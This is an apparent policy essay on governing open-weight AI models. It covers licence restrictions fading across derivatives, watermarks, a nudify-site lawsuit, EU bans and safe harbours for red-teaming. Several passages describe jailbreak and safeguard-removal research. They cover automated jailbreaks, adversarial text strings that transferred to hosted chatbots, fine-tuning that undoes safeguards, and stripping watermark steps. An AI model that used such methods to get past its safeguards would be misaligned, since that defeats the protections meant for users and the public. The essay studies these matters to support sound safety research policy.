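Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied derivatives of models instead of applications. They examined 2.1 million public model pages on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about a million links between a model and its derivative. They then started from 1,916 original models with use restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps, such as fine-tuning, merging with another model or compression.

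The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. On the fitted curve, it falls to about 35% after two steps and 20% after three. Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public information which restrictions applied. This was possible for 38% of models one step from the original and for 9% at seven steps. They define the "governance horizon" as the depth at which the share drops below 20%.

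The first step probably matters more than the seventh, because most derivatives are only a few steps from the original, and after one step an outsider already could not determine the restrictions on 62% of models. The share of models whose restrictions could be determined did not fall steadily with each further step, and rose above half at some depths between two and four steps. Merging also had a small effect. Models with both restricted and unrestricted parents ended up with a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted.

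Xu and colleagues compared these results with PyPI, a collection of Python software whose packages carry machine-readable lists of the other packages they need. Restrictive licence terms also weakened there over the first two steps, but then levelled off. The comparison is loose, because one measure tracks how strict copyleft terms are and the other tracks how visible use restrictions are. It still supports their explanation that a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's abilities automatically, while somebody has to restate the restrictions each time.

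Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a restriction still applies in law when outsiders can no longer find it, but it is harder to enforce against people who never saw it. These studies also cover only what people publish. Someone who alters a model and runs it on a private server leaves nothing on Hugging Face or GitHub for an auditor to read.

### Fingerprints, watermarks and family trees

Developers can sometimes identify a model even after somebody has removed its licence. To fingerprint a language model, the developer trains it before release to give a fixed, odd reply to a secret phrase. If a suspect service gives the same reply, it probably runs that model or a derivative. The developer can run this test without the service's weights. However, further fine-tuning can weaken the fingerprint, and an operator who learns the phrase can block it. Using the fingerprint as evidence may also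 mean revealing the phrase.

Lineage tools compare models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so software can often infer which base model a derivative came from. Tse and colleagues describe work that applies this idea to whole collections of models and arranges public ones in a searchable atlas. An atlas could correct a false or missing label on Hugging Face, but it cannot include private models.

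A watermark identifies a model's output. In a common method for text, a secret rule divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the program favours words from one half. Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of about 7. The probability of it containing 140 or more by chance is roughly one in a hundred million. But the program that picks the words applies this rule, so anyone running the model can use a program without it. The original code for Stable Diffusion added an invisible watermark to each picture in a separate step, and users could delete that step. Developers can try to train a watermark into the weights, but Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning or editing the weights can remove it.

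Even an intact watermark would identify only the model, because everyone who downloads the same weights produces pictures with the same mark. Only a provider of hosted access has account records to compare the pictures with. A developer with gated access could in principle give each approved person a differently marked copy, which would help identify who leaked the model.

The EU now requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, while PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports a delay until 2 December. The dates probably differ because systems already on the market had extra time. Large companies will probably comply, but people who sell illegal images have good reason not to. Tse and colleagues conclude that provenance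 tools make anonymous misuse harder and help with attribution afterwards, though people can defeat them with some effort. None of these tools shows whether a use was forbidden.

### A website that sells sexual images of real people

Suppose someone downloads an image model under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, fine-tunes it on pornography and opens a website. Customers upload photographs of clothed women and pay for fake nude versions. One customer sends a fake image to everyone in the pictured woman's office.

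| Who | What they may know | What they can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licensor | That the site seems to use its model | Claim a breach of the licence, or ask other companies to cut off the site | Its claims are uncertain and it has lost little money |
| The platform that hosts models | Who uploaded a file and how the page describes it | Remove the file and close the account | The operator may keep the model private |
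| The woman in the image | That the image exists, and perhaps who sent it | Demand its removal, sue, or report it to the authorities | She rarely knows which site made it |
| A prosecutor or other public lawyer | Whatever records the law lets them demand | Seek penalties, a court order or a conviction | The operator may be abroad or anonymous |

The operator has clearly breached the licence, which forbids harassment and breaking the law. The developer still has to learn about the site and link it to its model, perhaps with a fingerprint. It must then rely on the uncertain copyright and contract claims that Henderson and Lemley describe. Suing would also draw attention to what people can do with the model.

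A platform can act without going to court, but it has to decide what counts as a harmful model. Gorwa and Veale (2023) explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that AI systems are hard for platforms to govern because they can both contain content and serve as open-ended tools. The decision is easy when a model's page advertises that it undresses real people, but much harder when a general image model can do the same and also has thousands of harmless uses. Other companies may have more effect on this operator, because the website needs a domain name, a web host and a way to take payments. Any of these providers can withdraw its service without examining the model's weights.

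Like the victims of the Cambodian scam, the woman is not a party to the licence. Its ban on harassment is partly meant to protect people like her, but she ordinarily cannot enforce a promise that the operator made to the developer. Her rights come from laws on privacy, harassment and intimate images. Since 2020, for example, California has allowed people to sue anyone who makes and shares sexual images of them without their consent, including computer-generated ones. If she took the original photograph, she probably owns its copyright and can also send a takedown notice under the DMCA.

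She would still have to work out whom to sue. San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney, Yvonne Meré, said in the Los Angeles Times article *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) that the images have no marks linking them to a website. The woman is more likely to identify the customer who sent the picture, especially if he works with her. Her employer could dismiss him, and a court might order him to pay her, but neither would stop the website from serving other customers.

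### *People v. Sol Ecom*

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, brought a similar case in August 2024 against the owners of 16 popular "nudify" websites, which together had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The city attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) describes how developers published image models, other people fine-tuned them to make pornography, and website owners added a simple interface. When developers added safeguards to later versions, the earlier ones and their derivatives continued to circulate.

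The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows government lawyers to sue businesses for practices that break other laws. It alleges that the websites broke state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Chiu could therefore bring the case without showing which licence the sites had breached or who had developed their models. None of the named defendants is a model developer.

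According to the complaint, some of the sites told users to get consent from the people in the photographs but accepted any picture without checking. These rules resembled an unenforced acceptable use policy, and the people who wrote them profited when users broke them.

The city attorney took months to find the owners and did not identify several of them until March 2025. The named defendants came from the United States, Britain, Estonia, Spain and China. San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) announced the first result, a settlement that a court approved on 30 May 2025. It permanently barred the company Briver from operating such sites and required it to pay $100,000 in civil penalties. By then, ten sites were offline or unavailable in California, with help from some domain name registrars.

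By February 2026, a second defendant, Richard Tang, had settled, and 11 of the original sites had shut down, at least in California. Chiu reported this in an interview for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). He expected default judgments, which a court can give when a defendant fails to respond, against three companies in Britain and Estonia. He was still trying to serve court papers on the defendant in China. A default judgment may be hard to collect from a small foreign company, but it could help persuade a domain registrar to act.

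The case has probably made these sites harder to reach and less profitable to run, but it has done less for the people in the images. The $100,000 went to the city attorney's office, and Chiu told Mantzarlis that nobody can control an image or remove every copy once it has spread. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports legal experts' warnings that such litigation may prompt First Amendment challenges.

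Chiu has since turned to the companies that distribute the tools. In July 2026 he demanded by letter that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google remove five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). An app store is a better target than a developer whose weights are already public, because the store can stop further sales with one decision. People who have installed an app may be able to keep it, but it will stop working if it relies on servers that the operator shuts down.

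Victims can seek redress more easily when a large company runs the model itself, because they know whom to sue and the company may have records of what its users requested. A group of women has sued Elon Musk's company xAI over sexual deepfakes that they say its Grok chatbot produced. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. The court also allowed the women to use pseudonyms because it considered their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. These rulings do not decide whether xAI is liable.

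### Takedown rules and the EU ban

Takedown rules apply to images regardless of which model made them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required social media companies and similar platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A victim can use this process without finding the operator or the person who posted the image. The duty does not cover private messages or the model itself, which can still be used to make more images.

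In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires companies that host content to let anyone report illegal material. A host that knows about such material and leaves it online may lose its protection from liability. The Act defines illegal content broadly, so a victim could try to report a model whose page advertises that it undresses real people. The same process would be difficult to use against a general image model.

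The EU has also banned the tools themselves. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records that three new provisions of the AI Act began to apply on 2 December 2026. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the ban negotiators agreed in May covers AI systems whose purpose is to make sexual or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that providers put on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such content, and includes a rule for deployers, the people and organisations that use a system.

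The operator in the example would break the first rule by selling access in the EU. Releasing the tool under an open-source licence would not change this, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices. To act against the customer, the authorities would probably have to rely on national criminal law, because the Act does not treat someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes as a deployer.

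In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through Parliament, called the measure "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". That is a fair description for apps built for that purpose, but the rule on safety measures is less clear for developers of general image models. The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, so a bare file of weights might fall outside the ban even though an app containing the same weights is covered. If the ban does apply, regulators will have to decide which measures are reasonable when users can remove many of them. Tse and colleagues consider filtering harmful material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, so a developer that did this could argue more convincingly that its measures were reasonable than one that only supplied an optional filter.

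Companies that break the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) says the new law gives victims "a ban with teeth", but public authorities enforce it. A victim can complain to the national authority without proving a breach of contract or identifying the licence. The authority can then investigate and stop the service, but the Act does not itself require anyone to compensate the victim.

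### Giving victims rights under the licence

Licences could let people harmed by a breach enforce the use restrictions themselves, as Mitchell suggested. English law has allowed this since 1999 if a contract expressly gives an outsider the right to enforce a term. American courts can also let outsiders enforce a contract that the parties meant to benefit them. A developer's licence could therefore say that anyone who appears in a sexual image without consent may sue the user who made it. The victim could then sue even if the developer was unwilling to, and she could claim for her own loss, which is much larger than the developer's.

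Such a clause would help only against someone who had accepted the licence, and the victim would still have to find that person and identify the model. In California it might add little to the claim she already has. It could matter more where the law gives her no claim, but developers would need to choose carefully which terms third parties could enforce. Some RAILs forbid users to "disparage" others. If everyone could enforce that term, a politician might sue a satirist over mockery that defamation law allows.

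### Complaint channels and better model cards

McDuff and colleagues propose a public channel for reporting breaches, modelled on a question-and-answer site where people already discuss open-source licences. This would suit a developer who notices that a company has deleted the licence file, but a victim of sexual images would have to describe them in public. She needs a confidential channel and someone who has to reply. Small laboratories and universities may not have the staff for this, so several developers could share one service. Its staff might also notice when complaints from different people concern the same website, but a platform or public authority would still need to act on what they found.

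In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) want developers to publish more useful information with the weights. They examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

| What the model's documentation included | Models out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| An explicit licence | 425 |
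| Safety information | 376 |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 |

Chae and colleagues found that popular models did not have fuller safety documentation than less popular ones. Safety sections often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone had tested it or when its safeguards failed. They propose a standard safety card that names the models a developer built on, explains where the model's safety behaviour came from and reports tests in realistic conditions. They would combine this card with standard use policies and with licences written for open-weight models.

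A safety card would make it easier to trace which earlier models a model was built from, and it could warn a careful business that fine-tuning had weakened a safeguard. A company would also find it harder to claim it had never seen the restrictions. The operator of a nudify site would leave the card out, so this proposal helps mainly with honest mistakes.

### Duties and liability for hosts

Platforms could prevent many of the missing notices by adding the full licence text whenever a developer selects a licence. This would take little effort and would not require the platform to judge how anyone uses the model. Recovering lost restrictions is harder. Xu and colleagues simulated rules that make a model inherit its parents' restrictions and found that these did not change the seven-step horizon until the platform enforced them for at least half of the models with missing licence information.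 Many families of models have no known licence anywhere in their history, so their descendants have no recorded restrictions to inherit.

A duty to declare a licence for every model worked better in the simulation.

| Share of unlabelled models covered | Average horizon with compulsory declarations |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.3 steps |
| 50% | 8.5 steps |
| 75% | 19.8 steps |

Part of this improvement comes from the simulation's assumption that a model was restricted if nothing in its history indicated which terms applied. A platform that did the same would produce clear labels, but some would describe restrictions that no developer had written. Xu and colleagues would also attach a signed record of the licence to the weights, or keep a register of derivatives that does not rely on each developer to restate the terms. They acknowledge that the technology is at an early stage. An operator who wanted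 to hide a model's origin could also remove the record or never register the derivative.

Tse and colleagues argue that platforms and the companies that run models should take over checking customers' identities and monitoring use. This duty suits a company that runs models for customers better than a site that only distributes files. Such a site could record who downloaded a model but not what they did with it afterwards, and the records would reduce the privacy of thousands of harmless users.

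*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harm, with the EU's revised Product Liability Directive as a model. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for some kinds of harm, including medically recognised psychological harm, without having agreed to any licence. They must still show that a defect caused the harm. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone who substantially modifies a product can also become liable as its manufacturer. In the example, that person is probably the website's operator, whom the victim would still have to find.

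## Whether strict terms deter safety research

An image model's licence rarely affects the operator of a nudify website, because he hides his identity. But a researcher who tests the same model publishes under her own name and works for a university with lawyers. If she tests whether the model will make images that its licence forbids, her published results may be evidence that she broke the terms.

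Critics of strict terms argue that this discourages research the public needs. Their argument has four premises:

1. Testing a model's safeguards often breaches its terms.
2. A breach exposes the tester to suspension or legal threats.
3. Testers therefore avoid the work or hide it.
4. The public then learns less about the risks.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of the argument that strict terms deter safety research. Its 23 authors reviewed the policies of seven developers and drew partly on their own experience of testing AI systems.

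### Testing a model by breaking its rules

Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its flaws. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will write hate speech has to ask it for hate speech. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a study that took its 13 test scenarios, including fraud and malware, from OpenAI's list of prohibited uses. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others ruled out many common tests, including jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model does something its developer trained it to refuse.

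One objection is that developers did not aim these bans at researchers and often ignored breaches. Longpre and colleagues accept that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Some developers also offered a safe harbour, a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. But these promises mostly covered tests for conventional security flaws, such as flaws that allow unauthorised access to accounts, and developers did not explain which tests of a model's behaviour they would allow. Researchers therefore depended on the company's tolerance, which it could withdraw without notice.

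### Suspensions and legal threats

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check how often this happened or what each researcher had done.

The one case they describe concerns Reid Southen, an artist and one of the 23 authors. He found that Midjourney's image generator produced what he and the psychologist Gary Marcus called visual plagiarism. Midjourney banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees. The bans took up his time, but he opened new accounts and finished the project.

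Evidence of legal threats is weaker. Midjourney's terms warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". That could worry someone testing whether the model copies films, but it is addressed to every user. In 2024 OpenAI argued in court that The New York Times had in effect hacked ChatGPT when it gathered evidence for its copyright lawsuit, but a newspaper suing OpenAI is in a different position from a university laboratory. The second premise is therefore well supported for suspensions but only weakly supported for lawsuits.

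### Research that people avoid

Deterrence is hard to measure because a study that nobody starts leaves no record. Longpre and colleagues rely on informal discussions with people who test models. Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting. Some chose milder attacks, some tested text when images would have been more revealing, and some shared their findings only with close contacts.

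Longpre and colleagues call this sample skewed because it leaves out people who were deterred altogether. That would make deterrence look smaller than it is. But the people in the discussions also wanted new protections, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem.

The Copyright Office examined a more specific example. *Masterkey*, a 2024 study, tested automated jailbreaks on several chatbots. It tested Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, only in a small trial outside the main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended the researchers' accounts after repeated attempts. The study also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard without reporting any trouble. Strict enforcement narrowed the study, though most of it went ahead.

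Research on social media may show how far deterrence can go. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them. AI developers had made far fewer threats, so the example shows that AI researchers could be deterred but is little evidence that they already have been.

There is also little direct evidence that researchers hide their work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions lead people to hide their activity when they have no supervised alternative. It cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Employees who want help with office tasks have different motives from researchers who want to publish, but the survey suggests that a ban can leave an organisation knowing less about how its people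 use AI without stopping them from using it.

### What the public misses

In 2024 most independent testing focused on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama models, whose weights researchers could run without risking account suspension. The public therefore learned more about those models than about Ernie or Inflection's chatbot. Terms are only part of the explanation, since researchers also prefer popular models that are easy to connect to their own software.

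Testing by developers and the outsiders they invite may not replace independent research. Longpre and colleagues found that company reports on internal testing were largely impossible to reproduce, and a company that chooses its outside testers can avoid awkward ones. Independent researchers had found that safeguards could fail in languages with little training data, and that customers could undo safeguards through a provider's own fine-tuning service without the provider noticing. The companies might have found these flaws themselves, but would not have been required to disclose them.

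### How a term that might fail in court still deters

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many model terms. Henderson also co-wrote the safe-harbour proposal. The two positions are compatible because a provider can close an account without going to court, and the researcher may then lose access that her other projects need.

Legal risk can also deter people who would probably win in court. Suppose a small security firm estimates a 2% chance that publishing a test will lead to a dispute that would cost $250,000 to defend. The firm bears the whole expected cost of $5,000, while most of the benefit goes to the model's users, who pay the firm nothing. Similarly, a university's lawyer may be blamed if a project ends in a lawsuit but get little credit if it succeeds. It is easier for her to recommend a different project than to work out whether federal copyright law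 overrides the contract.

A developer that never intends to sue researchers gives up very little by promising not to, and the promise removes most of this cost.

### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed two promises, because a researcher who cannot be sued can still lose her account.

| | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| The developer promises | Not to sue over good-faith research, and to waive any terms that forbid it | To make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to restore accounts it suspended wrongly |
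| The researcher must | Test only permitted systems, protect other people's data and report flaws promptly | Follow the same rules |
| What remains difficult | Prosecutors and other companies are not bound | The provider has to distinguish researchers from attackers |

The researcher would keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so that the developer could fix it. The promises would cover any output that the use policy forbids, including biased or abusive text. They would not protect someone who broke the criminal law. In some countries it may be illegal to make certain images even to test a model, so the proposal asks governments to provide guidance or protection for such tests.

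Under the existing safe harbours, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This makes the protection least reliable after a researcher has found something embarrassing, which is when she most needs it. Longpre and colleagues wanted someone else to be able to review the companies' judgement.

They suggested two ways of protecting researchers' accounts. Under the first, universities or non-profit organisations would approve researchers, give them access through the organisation's own account and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Under the second, a developer would keep its normal enforcement but offer a transparent appeal process that explains its decisions, preferably with an independent reviewer. Approval in advance protects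 long projects better, but appeals can help people whom no institution has approved.

Approval programmes run by the developers worked unevenly. Some applicants never received an answer, and researchers strongly suspected that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped. A university could have favourites too, but it would have less reason to reject a project whose results might hurt the developer's sales.

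The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* announced an open letter that accompanied the proposal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by some of the proposal's authors. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though it remained unclear which tests this covered. The brief found that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection, even though many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

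Longpre and others developed the proposal in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include a legal safe harbour, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected by the flaw. The shared system matters especially for open-weight models, because a report sent only to the original developer does not warn the companies that run derivatives.

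### The Copyright Office's refusal

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the DMCA's ban on bypassing technical locks. In the 2024 round, researchers and security groups asked for an exemption to test whether AI systems are trustworthy. Organisations that manage the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed it, fearing the wording could cover disc players.

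The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the request. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) confirms that the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full. The Register called the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but she concluded that companies' control of their own hosted services caused the difficulties, and that an exemption would not have stopped Baidu from suspending an account. The supporters also gave no example of research abandoned because of this law. This mattered to her because she thought the law probably did not apply to the tests they described.

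The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the government agency she had to consult, supported the exemption. It gave more weight than she did to researchers' statements that the law deterred them. It also saw more legal risk in their work, because it thought the law might cover a jailbreak that made a model reveal its hidden instructions.

The refusal still helped the researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that supporters had repeatedly asked for confirmation that their methods did not violate this law, and that the reasons for the refusal provided it. A university lawyer can now cite the Copyright Office's view, but the decision does not protect researchers from suspensions or breach-of-contract claims.

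The refusal is also evidence against the third premise, but only for one law. The Register asked whether the ban on bypassing locks deterred research and accepted that suspensions did cause some difficulty. The U.S. Copyright Office has begun the next round, asking for proposals by 24 August 2026 for exemptions that would run from October 2027.

### What developers offered by late 2026

Protection for conventional security research is now fairly common. OpenAI invites good-faith reports of vulnerabilities and pays rewards for some of them. IBM (2025) has a safe harbour for people who investigate a "security flaw or vulnerability" while avoiding harm. That wording clearly covers someone who finds a way into another customer's account, but it may not cover someone who finds that a model gives worse advice to women.

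The Copyright Office's existing exemption for security research uses the same phrase. The telecommunications agency suggested that biased output could count as a vulnerability, but the Register declined to adopt this reading. A security safe harbour may therefore not cover researchers who study bias or self-harm.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs reward programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith testing of AI systems. CyberScoop reports that it was meant to build on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security research, and that it extends to AI safety and unintended behaviour. This is much closer to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. However, it binds only the organisations that adopt it, so a prosecutor or another company can still act against researchers.

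HackerOne also offers guidance on borderline cases in its general *Safe Harbor* for security research. Under it, research for extortion does not qualify, and researchers should ask before doing anything doubtful. If they later disagree with the company, both should look to common practice in security research. That works in a field with decades of established practice, but researchers who test whether a chatbot encourages delusions have far fewer precedents.

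Some evaluators get stronger protection by signing an agreement with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators who work inside a company keep full editorial control. It suggests a safe harbour that covers the agreed methods and ends if an evaluator goes beyond them, but warns that negotiating such terms makes agreements slower and more expensive. A large evaluation organisation can handle the delay and afford the expense, but a student who happens to notice something odd needs a promise of protection that already applies to everyone.

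### Why downloaded models are different

Strict terms probably deter less research on open-weight models than on hosted ones. Nobody can suspend a researcher's access to a model she runs on her own machine. The Copyright Office found no instance in which the law on technical locks had hindered research on open models, and independent testing had concentrated on Llama because its weights were available.

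Some licence terms still give universities and companies reason to worry.

| Licence term | Research it may cover | Why the answer is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Research use only | A paid safety audit by a security firm | The work is research, but the firm earns money from it |
| No malware or other harmful output | Asking for malware to see whether the model refuses | The output is forbidden, though nobody uses it |
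| No training of other models | Using a model's harmful answers to teach another model to refuse | The purpose is safety, but the second model improves |

Whether a ban covers safety research depends on its wording. The general BigScience licence forbids spreading false information in order to harm people, and a tester who deletes the results has no such intention. A flat ban on creating malware has no exception for good motives. Llama 2's licence banned using the model's output to improve rival models, so a team that used its worst answers to make a competing chatbot safer would have broken the plain words of the licence.

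Longpre and colleagues point out that Meta also reserved the right to revoke researchers' access to Llama 2. The model's licence ended if somebody used its output in intellectual property litigation. After a revocation, a university would still have its copy, but it would have to abandon its project or continue without permission.

This problem is smaller for newer models. Under Apache 2.0, researchers may attack gpt-oss and the recent Google and Meta models however they like, provided they obey the law. The problem remains for older models and for those under RAILs or custom licences. The many models on Hugging Face with no stated licence may worry a careful lawyer even more.

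### Two access disputes in 2026

After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 because hosted models had blocked legitimate work. The company blamed the providers' automated safeguards, not their written terms, and did not name the providers. A clause allowing research would not have helped unless the filters also identified the people it protected.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that defenders in the middle of an attack cannot risk "getting your account flagged". Delangue has an interest in this conclusion because his company's business depends on open models, but its advice to choose and test a locally run model before an emergency seems sound. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, gives the same advice and adds, "An exception process is not a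 fallback; a tested model is." Even a fair appeal is useless to someone under attack that night if it takes three days. Because GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, Hugging Face's staff also had no use restrictions to interpret.

The other dispute concerns the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Forlini reports that the US government imposed the controls after hearing of a jailbreak that got past Fable's safeguards on hacking tasks. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about similar safeguards. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, later cited Hugging Face's experience as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily.

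These events give developers conflicting incentives. If one jailbreak can take a product off the market, a company has a strong reason to let friendly researchers find it first, but also a reason to discourage anyone who might publish it. A safe harbour with a fixed period of confidentiality would help the company find jailbreaks first and limit its ability to discourage publication.

### Published attacks and the value of vetting

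Developers have a reasonable case for some restrictions. A paper that explains how to defeat a safeguard can help criminals as well as engineers, and an attack developed on one model may work on others. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of seemingly random text that could make a chatbot answer a harmful request. Some of these strings also worked on hosted chatbots, including ChatGPT and Bard. Closing the researchers' accounts would not have stopped them from finding the strings, because they ran the open-weight models on their own computers.

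Researchers can reduce the danger by publishing a few shortened examples and leaving out the most harmful output, as several studies put before the Copyright Office did. Waiting 90 days to publish also helps when a provider can repair a hosted model for everyone. It helps much less with open weights, because old copies stay vulnerable. But anyone with the weights can already remove a model's refusals cheaply, so publishing another way to do it may add little risk. A method that draws out a new dangerous ability would deserve more caution.

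Vetting protects users because fewer people get access without the usual safeguards. The Register had significant reservations about authorising people to bypass controls on servers they had no right to use. She mentioned the risk of abuse and the cost of running large models, which could make companies less willing to offer free services. But vetting by the developer brings back the problem of favouritism. It can also disadvantage people who study attacks, as Hanna Foerster found, even though safeguards can't be tested without attacking them.

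### A research exception in plain words

A workable exception would protect people according to what they do, because an employer's name is poor evidence of good faith. It could read as follows:

1. Anyone may test this model in good faith, whether or not someone pays them.
2. A test may produce output that these terms forbid, remove safeguards from a downloaded copy, or use the output to train another model, as far as the test requires.
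3. Testers must not target real people or enter other people's systems without permission. They must store dangerous output securely and obey the criminal law.
4. Testers must write down their plan beforehand and report serious flaws promptly. They must wait 90 days before publishing details that would help an attacker, and the developer may not forbid publication after that.
5. The developer will not sue over a test that follows these rules. If it suspends a tester's account, it will give reasons, and a reviewer it does not employ will decide any appeal within ten working days.
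6. Anyone who passes on the use restrictions must pass on this exception as well.

Most of this follows Longpre and colleagues, but the written plan, the permission to train another model and the last rule are additions. That permission and the last rule are mainly for open-weight models. Without the last rule, a company that fine-tuned the model could keep the restrictions and drop the protection for researchers.

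Suppose a hosted chatbot refuses to write scam messages in English, and a doctoral student suspects that it will write them in Zulu. She records her plan and sends 500 requests, and an automated filter suspends her account. The reviewer compares the requests with her plan and restores the account. She reports the flaw, the developer repairs it, and she publishes the failure rate with a few shortened examples. She may still have lost two weeks, so a longer project would need approval in advance. If she had downloaded the model instead, nobody would have interrupted her, and the second rule would have given her university's lawyer a reason to approve the project.

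A scammer could send the same 500 requests and call them research, and on the first day his account would look just like hers. The filter would suspend him too, and he could appeal with a plan that a chatbot wrote in a minute. The reviewer should therefore look more closely at the requests than at the plan. A test does not need replies from real victims or instructions for paying into a particular bank account. A careful scammer might still fool the reviewer and gain some weeks of access. He would gain much more if the provider switched off its filters for everyone who claimed to be a researcher, so the exception leaves the filters on and suspends accounts before reviewing them. It also gives him no legal protection once he contacts a victim, because that breaks the third rule.

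A research exception gives almost nothing to someone who downloads a model to misuse it, because he has no account to lose and was going to ignore the licence anyway. A developer can therefore add such an exception to an open-weight licence with little risk of helping him.

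## Laws on who may publish and obtain model weights

No law requires developers to include a research exception in their licences, and most governments let developers decide whether to restrict use or release a model in stages. A government can rely on these choices, as the EU does when it exempts some open-source models from duties. It can also dictate licence terms, as California has tried to do, or decide for itself whether a model is released, as bills before the US Congress would allow.

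### California's duty to revoke licences

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to put hidden labels in AI-made images, video and audio so that people can find out which system made a file. A developer can label files on its own service, but a company that licenses the model from it could remove the labelling step. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* preserves the Act's original rule, under which a developer had to revoke the licence of a company it knew had removed the labels.

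The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026. The revocation rule was in force for less than two months, because on 30 September the state enacted SB 1000 (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026), which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 replaces revocation with a process of notice, repair and reporting.

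| | From 2 August 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with more than a million monthly users | Anyone who produces a system that the public in California can use |
| When granting a licence | Require licensees by contract to keep the labels working | Tell licensees about their duties under the Act |
| On learning of a breach | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, end the licensee's permission or send a notice |
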